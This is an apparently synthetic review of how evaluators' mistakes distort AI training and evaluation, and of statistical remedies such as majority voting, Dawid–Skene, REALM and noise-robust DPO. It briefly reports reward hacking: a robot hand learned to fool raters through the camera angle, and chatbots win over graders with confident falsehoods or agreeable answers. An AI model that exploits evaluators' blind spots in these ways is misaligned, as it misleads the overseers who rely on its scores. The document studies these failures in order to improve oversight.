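# Evaluators with limited knowledge: how their errors enter AI training and evaluation, and designs that account for them

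## How evaluators' judgements are used, and what is assumed about them

Developers score an AI system's outputs to compare the finished system with its rivals and, during training, to adjust the system to produce more of whatever scored well. The scores come from evaluators, which may be people (raters), lists of the answers that a test counts as correct (answer keys) or other AI models (machine judges). The usual methods treat evaluators' judgements as correct apart from random errors. This simplification is reasonable when the questions are easy for the evaluator, but less so when the system writes code or medical advice that the evaluator cannot check.

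*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that researchers who work on measurement and those who work on training seldom cite each other, although both need a way to score how good an output is. An evaluator's mistake can therefore put the wrong system at the top of a ranking, and it can also cause a system to learn the wrong thing.

### Answer keys and preference comparisons

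A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. A program compares the system's answers with the key, and the score is the share that match. Examples include MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe such tests as the most common way to evaluate language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), partly because they are inexpensive and anyone can repeat them. Developers can also use an answer key in training, by rewarding the system each time its answer matches. Both uses require questions whose answers somebody can write down in advance. Chiang and colleagues add that for many complex tasks, establishing the ground truth (the correct answer, whether or not any evaluator knows it) is hard and sometimes impossible.

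The other method, the preference comparison, is less demanding because the evaluator only has to pick the better of two outputs. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, uses these comparisons. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from "Model A" and "Model B", then votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so that, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes, nobody can judge a model by its reputation. Arena's founders chose comparisons over absolute marks because strangers are unlikely to share a marking scheme.

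### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, also relies on preference comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. About an hour of these choices was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method was appealing because a person who can neither perform a backflip nor specify one in code can still recognise one. It therefore depends on evaluators being able to recognise good behaviour when they see it.

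*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text. The procedure has three steps.

1. About 40 contractors write good answers to prompts, and the developers train the language model to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
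2. The model produces between four and nine answers to each of a further set of prompts (33,000 in all), and contractors rank them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The developers then train a reward model on these pairs. It is a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, and training pushes that number up for the answer the rater preferred and down for the other.
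3. The language model answers new prompts, about 31,000 of them, with no human looking on. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The last step carries a safeguard. If x is the prompt and y the answer, the quantity that training maximises is roughly

r(x, y) − λ · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the system now gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that it would have done so after step one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become much more likely than it used to be must earn a higher score to be worth it. The developers add this term because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters, and a system that drifts far enough will find answers that score well for bad reasons.

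Raters preferred the trained model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Companies now rarely run the steps only once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the comparisons, the reward model and the prompts they test on. Some replace the raters in step two with a machine judge, which is cheaper but may pass its own biases on to the new system. Others use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In all these variants, the ground truth affects training only to the extent that a rater or machine judge noticed it.

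### The Bradley–Terry formula

Step two needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two outputs, and the left-hand side is the chance that a rater picks A. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 point higher, 88% when it scores 2 higher and 98% when it scores 4 higher. Chess ratings similarly use the difference in points to predict who wins. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model can therefore rank two bad answers without indicating that both are bad.

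Fitting the formula to raters' choices gives estimates of the scores. If raters pick A over B in 75 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(75/25), or about 1.1. Arena uses this method to estimate one score for each language model, and reward models are trained with it to score each answer to each prompt.

The formula describes people's choices fairly well. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it errs systematically when the two models are closely related. For example, Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their records against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this improved the predicted odds between related models and left the order of the leaderboard almost unchanged. *The Leaderboard Illusion*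 (2025) lists other conditions that Arena's scores depend on, including unbiased sampling of match-ups and a chain of match-ups connecting every model to every other. These issues matter to anyone running a leaderboard, but they concern whether the scores summarise the votes correctly. Scores that do so could still be wrong about the quality of the answers, because the votes themselves could be wrong.

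Reading the scores as measures of quality is a bolder step, and nothing in the formula requires it. A score is the number that best accounts for the raters' choices, so it measures quality only if the raters perceive quality. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual picture, in which a person's desires fit some reward function and their feedback depends on those desires, the example and random noise. It then lists ways in which real feedback departs from this picture.

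Developers who adopt this picture also assume that errors are random and become rare as the gap in quality grows. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes this assumption explicit in its simulated raters, who pick the better of two answers with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β · Δr)), where Δr is the true gap in quality and β is the rater's reliability. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the rater becomes perfect. With β at zero or above, the model cannot represent a rater who picks the worse answer more than half the time.

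Christiano and colleagues had already found the assumption too generous. They supposed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other. In their model, raters choose the better clip at most 95% of the time, but the extra mistakes are still random. The plain formula also treats all raters as identical, although, as Liu and colleagues observe, they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Giving each rater a separate β helps somewhat, but it cannot describe a rater who is excellent on tax law and hopeless on chemistry.

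Arena's *FAQ* tells visitors that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". Ordinary statistics supports this if the leaderboard is read as a measure of what the community prefers, but reading it as a measure of which model gives right answers would also require the random-error assumption.

Scoring against an answer key rests on a simpler and stricter assumption, that the key is correct on every question. A benchmark score counts each match with the key as a success and each mismatch as the system's mistake. If an entry in the key is wrong, every system that answers that question correctly loses a mark, and running the test again repeats the same error.

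### Why an evaluator may be wrong

Evaluators make mistakes for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The most obvious reason is that they don't know the subject. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a report that contractors rating Google's Gemini models could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. They were told instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. This reply is fair for ratings of format, but a rating of the whole answer is harder to interpret when the rater understood only part of it.

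An evaluator may know the subject well and still not see what happened. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand trained on feedback from people who watched it on a flat screen. It learned to move between the camera and the object because, from that angle, this looked the same to the raters as reaching for it. Evaluators of written work can also lack information they need. A rater who reads a program without running it does not see how it behaves, and the contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts had wanted.

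Evaluators are also limited by time. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes guidelines for Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, that allowed raters in some cases to grade from what they already knew or a quick web search, without a rigorous fact check. One training example concerned the dose of a blood-pressure drug. When Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to check the facts in pairs of chatbot answers, each pair took three to five minutes.

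Finally, the evaluator may hold a false belief. A rater with a misconception confidently picks the wrong answer and sees no reason to spend longer on it or ask anyone, whereas a rater who knows nothing about the question may guess or admit to not knowing. Sometimes the false belief comes from the output itself, since a chatbot that states a falsehood confidently can persuade the person grading it.

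Two people who disagree about which of two poems is better may simply have different tastes. Neither need be mistaken, and no amount of knowledge would bring them to agree. In the data, such disagreements look the same as those caused by error. When Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge a sample of Arena votes, the experts disagreed with each other on 10% to 20% of them, mostly because the prompt had no right answer. Ordinary voters disagreed with the experts somewhat more often, which Chiang and colleagues attributed mostly to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. The raters in Ouyang and colleagues' project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but this doesn't measure how often they were right, since raters can disagree over taste without being wrong or agree because they share a misconception. The question of evaluator error therefore arises only where a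 judgement can be right or wrong. *Cognitive Science*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), limits its research agenda in the same way by assuming that outputs have a quality which someone could in theory know, even if the raters cannot see it.

Statisticians distinguish random error from systematic error. Random error is independent from one judgement to the next, so it averages out over many judgements. Systematic error repeats in the same direction across judgements or raters, so averaging doesn't remove it. Slips of attention and blind guesses mostly cause random error, while a widespread misconception or a camera angle that misleads every rater causes systematic error. Haste and fatigue can cause either kind. Raters may occasionally press the wrong button, or they may all rely on the same shortcut, such as preferring the answer that sounds more confident.

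### A running example

Suppose a rater judges a long series of questions, each with two candidate answers, one of which is right. The rater knows the subject of half the questions, guesses on 30% and holds a common misconception about the remaining 20%. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Type of question | Share of questions | Chance of picking the right answer | Right picks per 100 questions | Wrong picks per 100 questions |
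|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater knows the subject | 50% | 95% | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Rater guesses | 30% | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| Rater holds a misconception | 20% | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| All questions | 100% | 66.5% | 66.5 | 33.5 |

The rater's overall accuracy of 66.5% is an average over three kinds of question. Given many comparisons by raters like this one, the fitted Bradley–Terry gap is 2.9 in favour of the right answer where the raters know the subject, zero where they guess, and 1.4 in favour of the wrong answer where they share the misconception. Someone who knew only the overall figure would take this for a noisy but useful rater, with a gap of 0.69 in favour of the right answer on every question. Almost half of all the errors come from the fifth of the questions where raters share the misconception, and more comparisons of the same sort would only measure the wrong gap there more precisely.

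Researchers hold four views about how to handle evaluators' errors. Some treat the errors as noise that more and better ratings will remove. A second group wants training to include an explicit model of what the evaluator knows and believes, a third wants to give the evaluator help, and a fourth looks for grading methods that don't require an evaluator who knows the answer. They disagree about how often answer keys and raters are wrong, and whether their errors are correlated; whether training amplifies those errors; whether anyone can infer an evaluator's limits from that evaluator's own judgements; and whether help works where the evaluator knows least.

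## The view that errors are noise which more and better ratings remove

Statisticians dealt with unreliable observers long before language models existed. They collect several judgements of each item and give more weight to the raters who prove reliable. Many people who build datasets also see evaluator error as a problem that money and care can solve. The case for this view is strong when errors are random, and some of these methods still work when some raters are usually wrong, as long as there aren't too many of them.

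### Majority voting

The mathematical case goes back to a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, each has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority's accuracy then rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties).

If each rater has the same chance p = 66.5% of being right on every question, a majority of three is right 73.9% of the time. All three are right 29.4% of the time (p³), and exactly two are right 44.4% of the time (3p²(1 − p)). A majority of five is right 78.8% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right about 96% of the time.

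Independence is the condition that is hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake, because they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned to think about the problem in the same way. One can restore independence by considering one question at a time and holding fixed everything the voters have in common. But then they must be better than chance on each question, not just on average.

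The raters in the running example are right 66.5% of the time on average, but they fail this stricter condition. Suppose that they all know the same half of the questions, guess on the same 30% and hold the same misconception about the same 20%, and that they otherwise err independently. A majority of three then does as follows:

- Where the raters know the subject, it is right 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3% of the time.
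- Where they guess, it is right 0.5³ + 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 50% of the time.
- Where they share the misconception, it is right 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 10.4% of the time.

Weighting these by the share of questions gives 0.5 × 99.3% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 10.4% = 66.7%. Two extra raters per question add 0.2 percentage points.

| Votes per question | Raters know the subject | Raters guess | Raters share a misconception | All questions | If raters were 66.5% accurate on every question |
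|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 20% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 50% | 10.4% | 66.7% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 50% | 5.8% | 66.1% | 78.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 50% | 0% | 65% | 100% |

With very many raters, the majority is right on all the questions raters know, half of those they guess and none of those they have misconceptions about, so its accuracy is 50% + 15% + 0% = 65%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the same limit generally as the chance that the facts available to voters favour the truth, plus half the chance that those facts favour neither answer.

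Voting removed the random slips on the known questions. It failed on the questions that raters misunderstood because all the raters in the example share the same misconception. A defender of this view can reply that real raters differ, and that if some of them do not hold the misconception, the task is to identify them and give their ratings more weight.

### Estimating each rater's error rates without a key

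Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this when nobody has the right answers. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors take the same patient's history and record different things. They gave each rater a table of error rates, which lists, for each true category, how often that rater assigns each possible label. The method starts from provisional answers, usually the majority's, and alternates between two steps:

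1. It treats the provisional answers as true and counts how often each rater gave each label to items of each category. This fills in the tables of error rates.
2. It uses the tables to recalculate, for every item, the probability of each possible answer. These probabilities become the new provisional answers.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. A rater who often disagrees with the current answers loses influence. This changes some of the answers, which changes the other raters' estimated error rates.

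Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which the method overrules a majority. An item belongs to category 1 or category 2, and 80% of all items belong to category 2. Two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The first two are rather careless: they put true category 2 items into category 1 40% and 30% of the time, and recognise true category 1 items 75% and 65% of the time. The third labels 80% of category 2 items correctly and mistakes only 10% of category 1 items for category 2. Multiplying the probabilities gives

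- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The majority's choice therefore has a probability of only 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%.

When there are two equally common categories and each rater is equally accurate on both, the method amounts to a weighted vote in which a rater with accuracy p has weight ln(p / (1 − p)). One rater who is right 95% of the time then outweighs seven who are right 60% of the time. A rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, since the method can reverse the labels. Passonneau and Carpenter used it on crowdsourced judgements of which sense a word had in a sentence. It gave an answer with high certainty for most instances, including words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as those from the conventional procedure.

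The method depends on its provisional answers being mostly right at the start. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many raters give wrong answers on purpose, it cannot separate "the truth from the lies". Honest mistakes have the same effect when raters share them. With very many raters like those in the running example, the method would accept the majority's answer on every question and judge each rater by agreement with it. Each rater would agree with the majority on 95% of the known questions, 50% of the guessed ones and 80% of the misconceived ones, so the method would estimate each rater's accuracy at 78.5%, which is twelve percentage points too high.

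### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

Some systematic errors are easier to remove because they belong to one rater. When raters give marks on a scale, some are consistently harsh, and others avoid the ends of the scale. Exam boards have long handled this with item response models, which estimate the quality of the work and the habits of the marker together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one to AI outputs. In their model, the log-odds that output n receives mark k rather than k − 1 from rater j on criterion i is

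θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

where θ_n is the output's quality, δ_i is how demanding the criterion is, ρ_j is the rater's severity and τ_jk describes how that rater uses the steps of the scale. If a severe rater gives a middling mark, the model infers a better output than it would from the same mark by a lenient one.

They tried it on 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries from 19 sources, including language models and human writers. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. On the raw averages, a conventionally trained model called T5 came first among the AI systems. After the correction, two models trained with RLHF ranked above it, one of which had been scored by unusually severe raters.

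Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their result a proof of concept, and it needs confirming. They fitted the model to each source of summaries separately because they could not estimate a version that covered all of them, so the corrected scores may not share one scale. The method also needs raters who score some of the same summaries, because otherwise it cannot distinguish a harsh rater from one who happened to get bad summaries. It measures severity relative to the other raters, so if all fifteen were too generous to fluent summaries with the same kind of factual slip, the correction would not remove their shared error.

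### Learning expertise during training

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels for each item, and a developer with a fixed budget often prefers to label more items once each. REALM, a method from Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, works with a single label per item, because it estimates the raters' reliability while it is fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further on labelled examples). For a question Q with K possible answers, it supposes that rater i gives the label y with probability

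β_i · P(y|Q) + (1 − β_i) / K

where P(y|Q) is the probability that the language model itself assigns to y, and β_i is the rater's expertise. At β_i = 1 the rater's labels follow the model's predictions, and at β_i = 0 the rater guesses. Training adjusts the model and every β_i together so as to make the observed labels as likely as possible. A rater whose labels keep surprising the model ends up with a low β_i and has less influence from then on.

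The gains were substantial on real crowdsourced data. In one dataset, workers had marked whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. Ghiasvand and colleagues kept the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed least, so reliability varied more than in an ordinary pool. With one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy, against 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. With all the labels, it reached 93.5%, against 91.6% for Dawid–Skene and 84.9% for majority voting. Training on the reference answers gave 96.3%. On a dataset whose raters were all about equally good, REALM made no difference, as expected.

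Simulated raters have a known accuracy, which can be compared with the expertise, β, that REALM learns for them. On the four datasets with three or more answer options, β was between 0.81 and 0.99 for raters who were right 90% of the time, 0.33 to 0.82 for those who were right half the time, and 0 to 0.26 for those who were right 10% of the time. REALM always ranked the raters correctly. Dawid–Skene did badly when two poor raters outnumbered one good one. On a set of four-option science questions, training on its answers gave 19.4% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, while REALM reached 56.6%. REALM has an advantage here because its language model already contains some information about the questions before it is trained on any labels, so it can favor the answers of a minority of raters.

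The estimates failed on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with only two options per question. A rater who was right 90% of the time received an estimate between 0.28 and 0.44. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that having only two options makes it harder to tell a reliable rater from one who is guessing. Preference comparisons also have two options, so this weakness matters for RLHF, although REALM was built for questions with a fixed list of answers.

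The formula has two further limits when raters have misconceptions. Its lowest setting is guessing, so it cannot describe the running example's raters on the questions they get wrong 80% of the time. And β_i is the same for every question in a dataset, although Ghiasvand and colleagues propose letting it vary with the question. They tested raters whose mistakes followed a fixed rule, and REALM kept an average lead of about five points. But each rater had a different rule, so the test doesn't show what happens when everyone makes the same mistake.

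Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use a similar model for preference comparisons by a chatbot's users. A user sees one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and picks the stronger model's answer with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), where μ is how often an attentive user would pick it and η is this user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. In simulations, dropping the least attentive fifth of users before training raised the trained model's win rate against the model before training, in one case from 63% to 67%.

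Their formula also shows that votes alone cannot establish how attentive a user is. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or attentive only a fifth of the time with μ = 1. Collecting more votes would not distinguish these cases, because both predict the same 60% rate. Cai and Li therefore obtain μ separately from the votes, and suggest estimating it by having experts label a few dozen comparisons.

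### Training on labels that are sometimes reversed

Developers can also change the training objective instead of changing the raters. There is good evidence that training tolerates random mistakes. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of a reward model's training labels with random ones, the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 comparison labels, and performance still improved with scale along much the same curve, though the results fit it slightly less closely. That is almost exactly the error rate in the running example, but this noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the better answer is always more likely to be chosen, so enough comparisons will reveal it.

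If the developer knows how often labels are reversed, it is possible to correct for it. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do so for direct preference optimisation. Training minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model disagrees with a label. Let L(w, l) be the ordinary loss when the label names w as the better answer and l as the worse, and let ε be the share of labels that are reversed. The corrected loss is

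L_ε(w, l) = [(1 − ε) · L(w, l) − ε · L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction removes the average contribution of the reversed labels. If w really is better, the rater says so with probability 1 − ε, and the loss is the expression above. With probability ε the rater says the opposite, and w and l swap places in that expression. In the average of the two cases, the L(l, w) terms cancel and the coefficient of L(w, l) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1. On average, then, the model trains as if every label were correct.

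Reversed labels increase the amount of data needed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of labels that are reversed, and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Reaching the same bound as with perfect labels therefore takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons when 20% of labels are reversed, and 25 times as many when 40% are. At 50% the labels carry no information. In practice developers don't know ε, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by trying several values and checking the results on held-out data.

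Using a single ε also assumes that every comparison is equally likely to be wrong. In the running example, the overall error rate is 33.5%, but the rate is 5% on known questions, 50% on guessed ones and 80% on misconceived ones. If f is the true error rate for a question, the corrected loss pushes the model towards the right answer with a net strength of (1 − 2f)/(1 − 2ε), where 1 is the push from perfect labels. The strength is 2.7 on the known questions, zero on the guessed ones and −1.8 on the misconceived ones. The average over all questions is 1, the same as with perfect labels. But ordinary training would push towards the misconception with a strength of only 0.6, so the correction triples that push.

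Newer methods do not assume a single error rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a reversal differ from one comparison to the next. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes another recent method that weighs each label against its reverse, much as Dawid and Skene would. Its own method also allows for the possibility that a pair contains no useful preference in either direction. These methods can describe the running example better than a fixed ε can, but only if the data contain some sign of which comparisons reflect the misconception.

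### How many comparisons are enough

Even perfectly independent judgements may be too few. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many comparisons an evaluation needs to show that raters prefer one system to another. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, the number is about

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

for a 90% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that does not exist. A system that wins 56% of the time has δ = 0.06 and needs about 731 decisive votes. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

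Lee examined 34 pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. In six pairs the win rate was within ten points of 50%, and a typical one of those six would need about 500 votes for a conclusive result. On a similar site for comparing computer code, 41% of pairs were that close. An inconclusive result often means that the evaluation was too small, so it is weak evidence that two systems are equally good. People who believe that errors are noise can take this as an argument for collecting more ratings.

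The same analysis shows that this argument can fail when judgements are even slightly correlated. Detecting a 55% win rate takes 1,051 independent votes. If every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.0001, it takes 1,174. At 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because votes with correlation ρ are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, here 1,000. Lee found practically no correlation between Arena votes on the same prompt, but visitors seldom type the same prompt, so there were few repeated judgements in which a correlation could have appeared.

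In the running example, 80% of raters pick the wrong answer on a misconceived question. Lee's formula implies that about 30 votes on such a question would establish the wrong preference, even if the votes are independent.

### Better ratings

Most of the evidence that quality matters more than quantity comes from data curation. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after checking. People verified a small part of the data under a strict protocol. Machine judges then labelled much more of it, using similar human-verified examples as a guide and concentrating on the kinds of comparison that the current reward model got wrong. The researchers trained their reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry formula and no special treatment of noise. Their best model with 8 billion parameters beat every earlier open reward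 model, including models with 70 billion, on all seven benchmarks they used.

Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, whereas about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best open model. Reversing the labels of pairs that the checks had rejected, and putting those pairs back, improved the results further. This suggests that many of the rejected labels were backwards, and that adding more labels from the same sources would have repeated the errors.

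A smaller experiment separated the effects of the different parts of the human checking. The same annotators worked on three comparable sets of pairs, and the researchers measured how much each set improved a reward model whose average score started at 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| The above, plus notes on the type of task and what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
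| The full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

Filtering by machine judges without any human guidance gained 0.1 points in a related test, which may be chance.

Liu and colleagues' results strongly support the claim that better ratings make better reward models. But annotators who saw only what an ordinary rater sees contributed about an eighth of the gain achieved by the full protocol, which required annotators to look up factual claims and have code run before judging it. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing what raters could find out, and averaging or reweighting their existing judgements cannot change that.

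## The view that training should model what the evaluator knows and believes

When developers cannot improve what raters know, they can still change how training interprets the raters' choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman argued for this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Suppose somebody walks past an open noodle bar to a vegetarian café and finds the café closed. A program that assumes people know their options cannot explain this choice, but one that allows for ignorance infers that the person prefers the café and did not know it was closed.

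Evans and colleagues wrote down how a person with given preferences would plan if some of the person's beliefs were false, or if the person tended to give in to temptation. They then used Bayes' rule to work backwards from the choice:

P(preferences, beliefs | choice) ∝ P(choice | preferences, beliefs) × P(preferences, beliefs)

When raters evaluate an AI system, their choices reflect both their preferences and their beliefs, some of which may be mistaken. The developer wants to learn the preferences without the mistaken beliefs. The simplest designs represent a rater's limits with a single number, and more ambitious ones also model what the rater thinks the system did.

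### How far to trust each comparison

Reward models often give more weight to an answer's length, or to its agreement with the user, than to its factual correctness. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, attribute much of this to raters who lack the knowledge or resources to judge the answers accurately. They adjust the Bradley–Terry formula for how well they expect a rater's feedback to match that rater's true preferences. A simple adjustment of this kind lets the rater's reliability, β, differ from one comparison to the next:

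P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A, B) · (r_A − r_B)))

where β(A, B) is high for comparisons that the rater can judge well and close to zero for those that the rater cannot. A lower β changes what a given split of votes implies. If 75 out of 100 raters prefer A, the gap in scores is 1.1 at β = 1 but 4.4 at β = 0.25, because raters who seldom notice a difference would favour A that clearly only if the difference were large.

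Singhal and colleagues tested their method in a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factual correctness than models from existing methods did. The formula above may explain this. If raters often miss factual errors, even a slight tendency to choose the correct answer implies that they care about correctness a good deal. It would take a further experiment to show that a chatbot trained with these preference models makes fewer false statements.

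In the running example, a β of zero correctly describes the questions on which raters guess, but not those on which they share a misconception. If the right answer keeps the higher score, the formula can at best predict an even split on these questions. Training can fit the votes much better by reversing the scores, so that the wrong answer leads and the raters look reliable. If 100 votes split 80 to 20 in favor of the wrong answer, the reversed scores make the data more than 200 million times as probable as guessing does. A developer who wants a low β on these questions therefore has to base it on something other than the fit to these votes.

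Some newer designs can represent a rater who is usually wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the chance of the reported label as

w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the true preference points the way the rater reported. At w = 1 training takes the label at face value, and at w = 1/2 the label carries no information. Below 1/2 it counts as evidence for the opposite answer. A genuine tie also corresponds to w = 1/2, so the weight alone does not show whether a rater was ignorant or the two answers were equally good.

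The table shows how much this could help in the running example if the developer somehow knew which kind each question was. It gives the share of all questions on which training would push towards the right answer, counting guessed questions as half right.

| Treatment of the misconceived questions | One vote per question | Very many votes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the votes | 66.5% | 65% |
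| Ignore the votes (w = 1/2) and choose at random | 72.5% | 75% |
| Reverse the votes (w below 1/2) | 78.5% | 85% |

Ignoring the misleading votes gains more than collecting any number of extra votes could. Reversing them doubles the gain but is riskier, because if the developer reverses votes on questions the raters understand, training will push the model towards wrong answers on those questions.

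Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) estimate trust separately for each rater while they learn the reward. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, trusts, ignores or reverses a rater's choices by giving that rater a positive, near-zero or negative weight. This suits a group in which some people answer wrongly on purpose. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* describes another method that learns workers' competence together with the scores of the items they compare. But once negative weights are possible, reversing the sign of every rater's weight and of the whole reward function leaves every prediction unchanged. The votes then fit good raters and perfectly mistaken ones equally well, so the developer needs some outside reason to believe the raters are good. As with REALM, each rater also has a single weight, while the running example would need one that changes from question to question.

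### Separating care from knowledge

A rater can deliberate carefully and still be wrong. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, represent care and knowledge by two different numbers, which together make up what they call the rater's competence. They describe each output by a list of features φ, such as how often a robot stumbles, and suppose that a list θ gives the true value of each feature. The rater has only an estimate of θ, written ϑ, and chooses by it:

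P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (φ_A − φ_B) · ϑ))

The number β measures how deliberately the rater chooses, and λ measures how much the rater knows. Each entry of ϑ, the rater's estimate of θ, follows a normal distribution centred on the true value with standard deviation 1/λ, so the estimate approaches θ as λ grows.

Suppose that A is better than B and that the gap between them equals one standard deviation of the error in a rater's estimate of that gap. About 16% of raters will then believe that B is better. A careless rater in this group sometimes picks A by accident, but a very deliberate one picks B almost every time. Asking the deliberate rater again would not help correct the error, and a developer who measured reliability by consistency would rate this person highly.

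Asking other people helps in this model because their estimates scatter around the truth. Fewer than half of the raters prefer the worse output, however small λ is. So the model represents private misconceptions well, but it cannot produce the shared misconceptions in the running example, because those would require the raters' estimates to be centred on the same false value.

Agnihotri and colleagues use the model to learn more from old preference data. Their learning program starts with comparisons from an imperfect rater, forms a range of plausible values for θ, and then requests new comparisons to narrow the range. When they also gave the program information about how competent the original rater was, the behaviour it learned came substantially closer to the best possible behaviour. They add that, in RLHF, λ can stand for how closely one user agrees with the general population, so the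 same formula covers both ignorance and unusual tastes.

### What the rater thinks happened

A reliability weight indicates how often a rater is wrong, but not in what direction or why. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) instead models the rater as having a belief about what the system did. The rater has sound values and would judge correctly with full information, apart from the usual random noise, but sees only part of what happened, such as a log file or a final answer.

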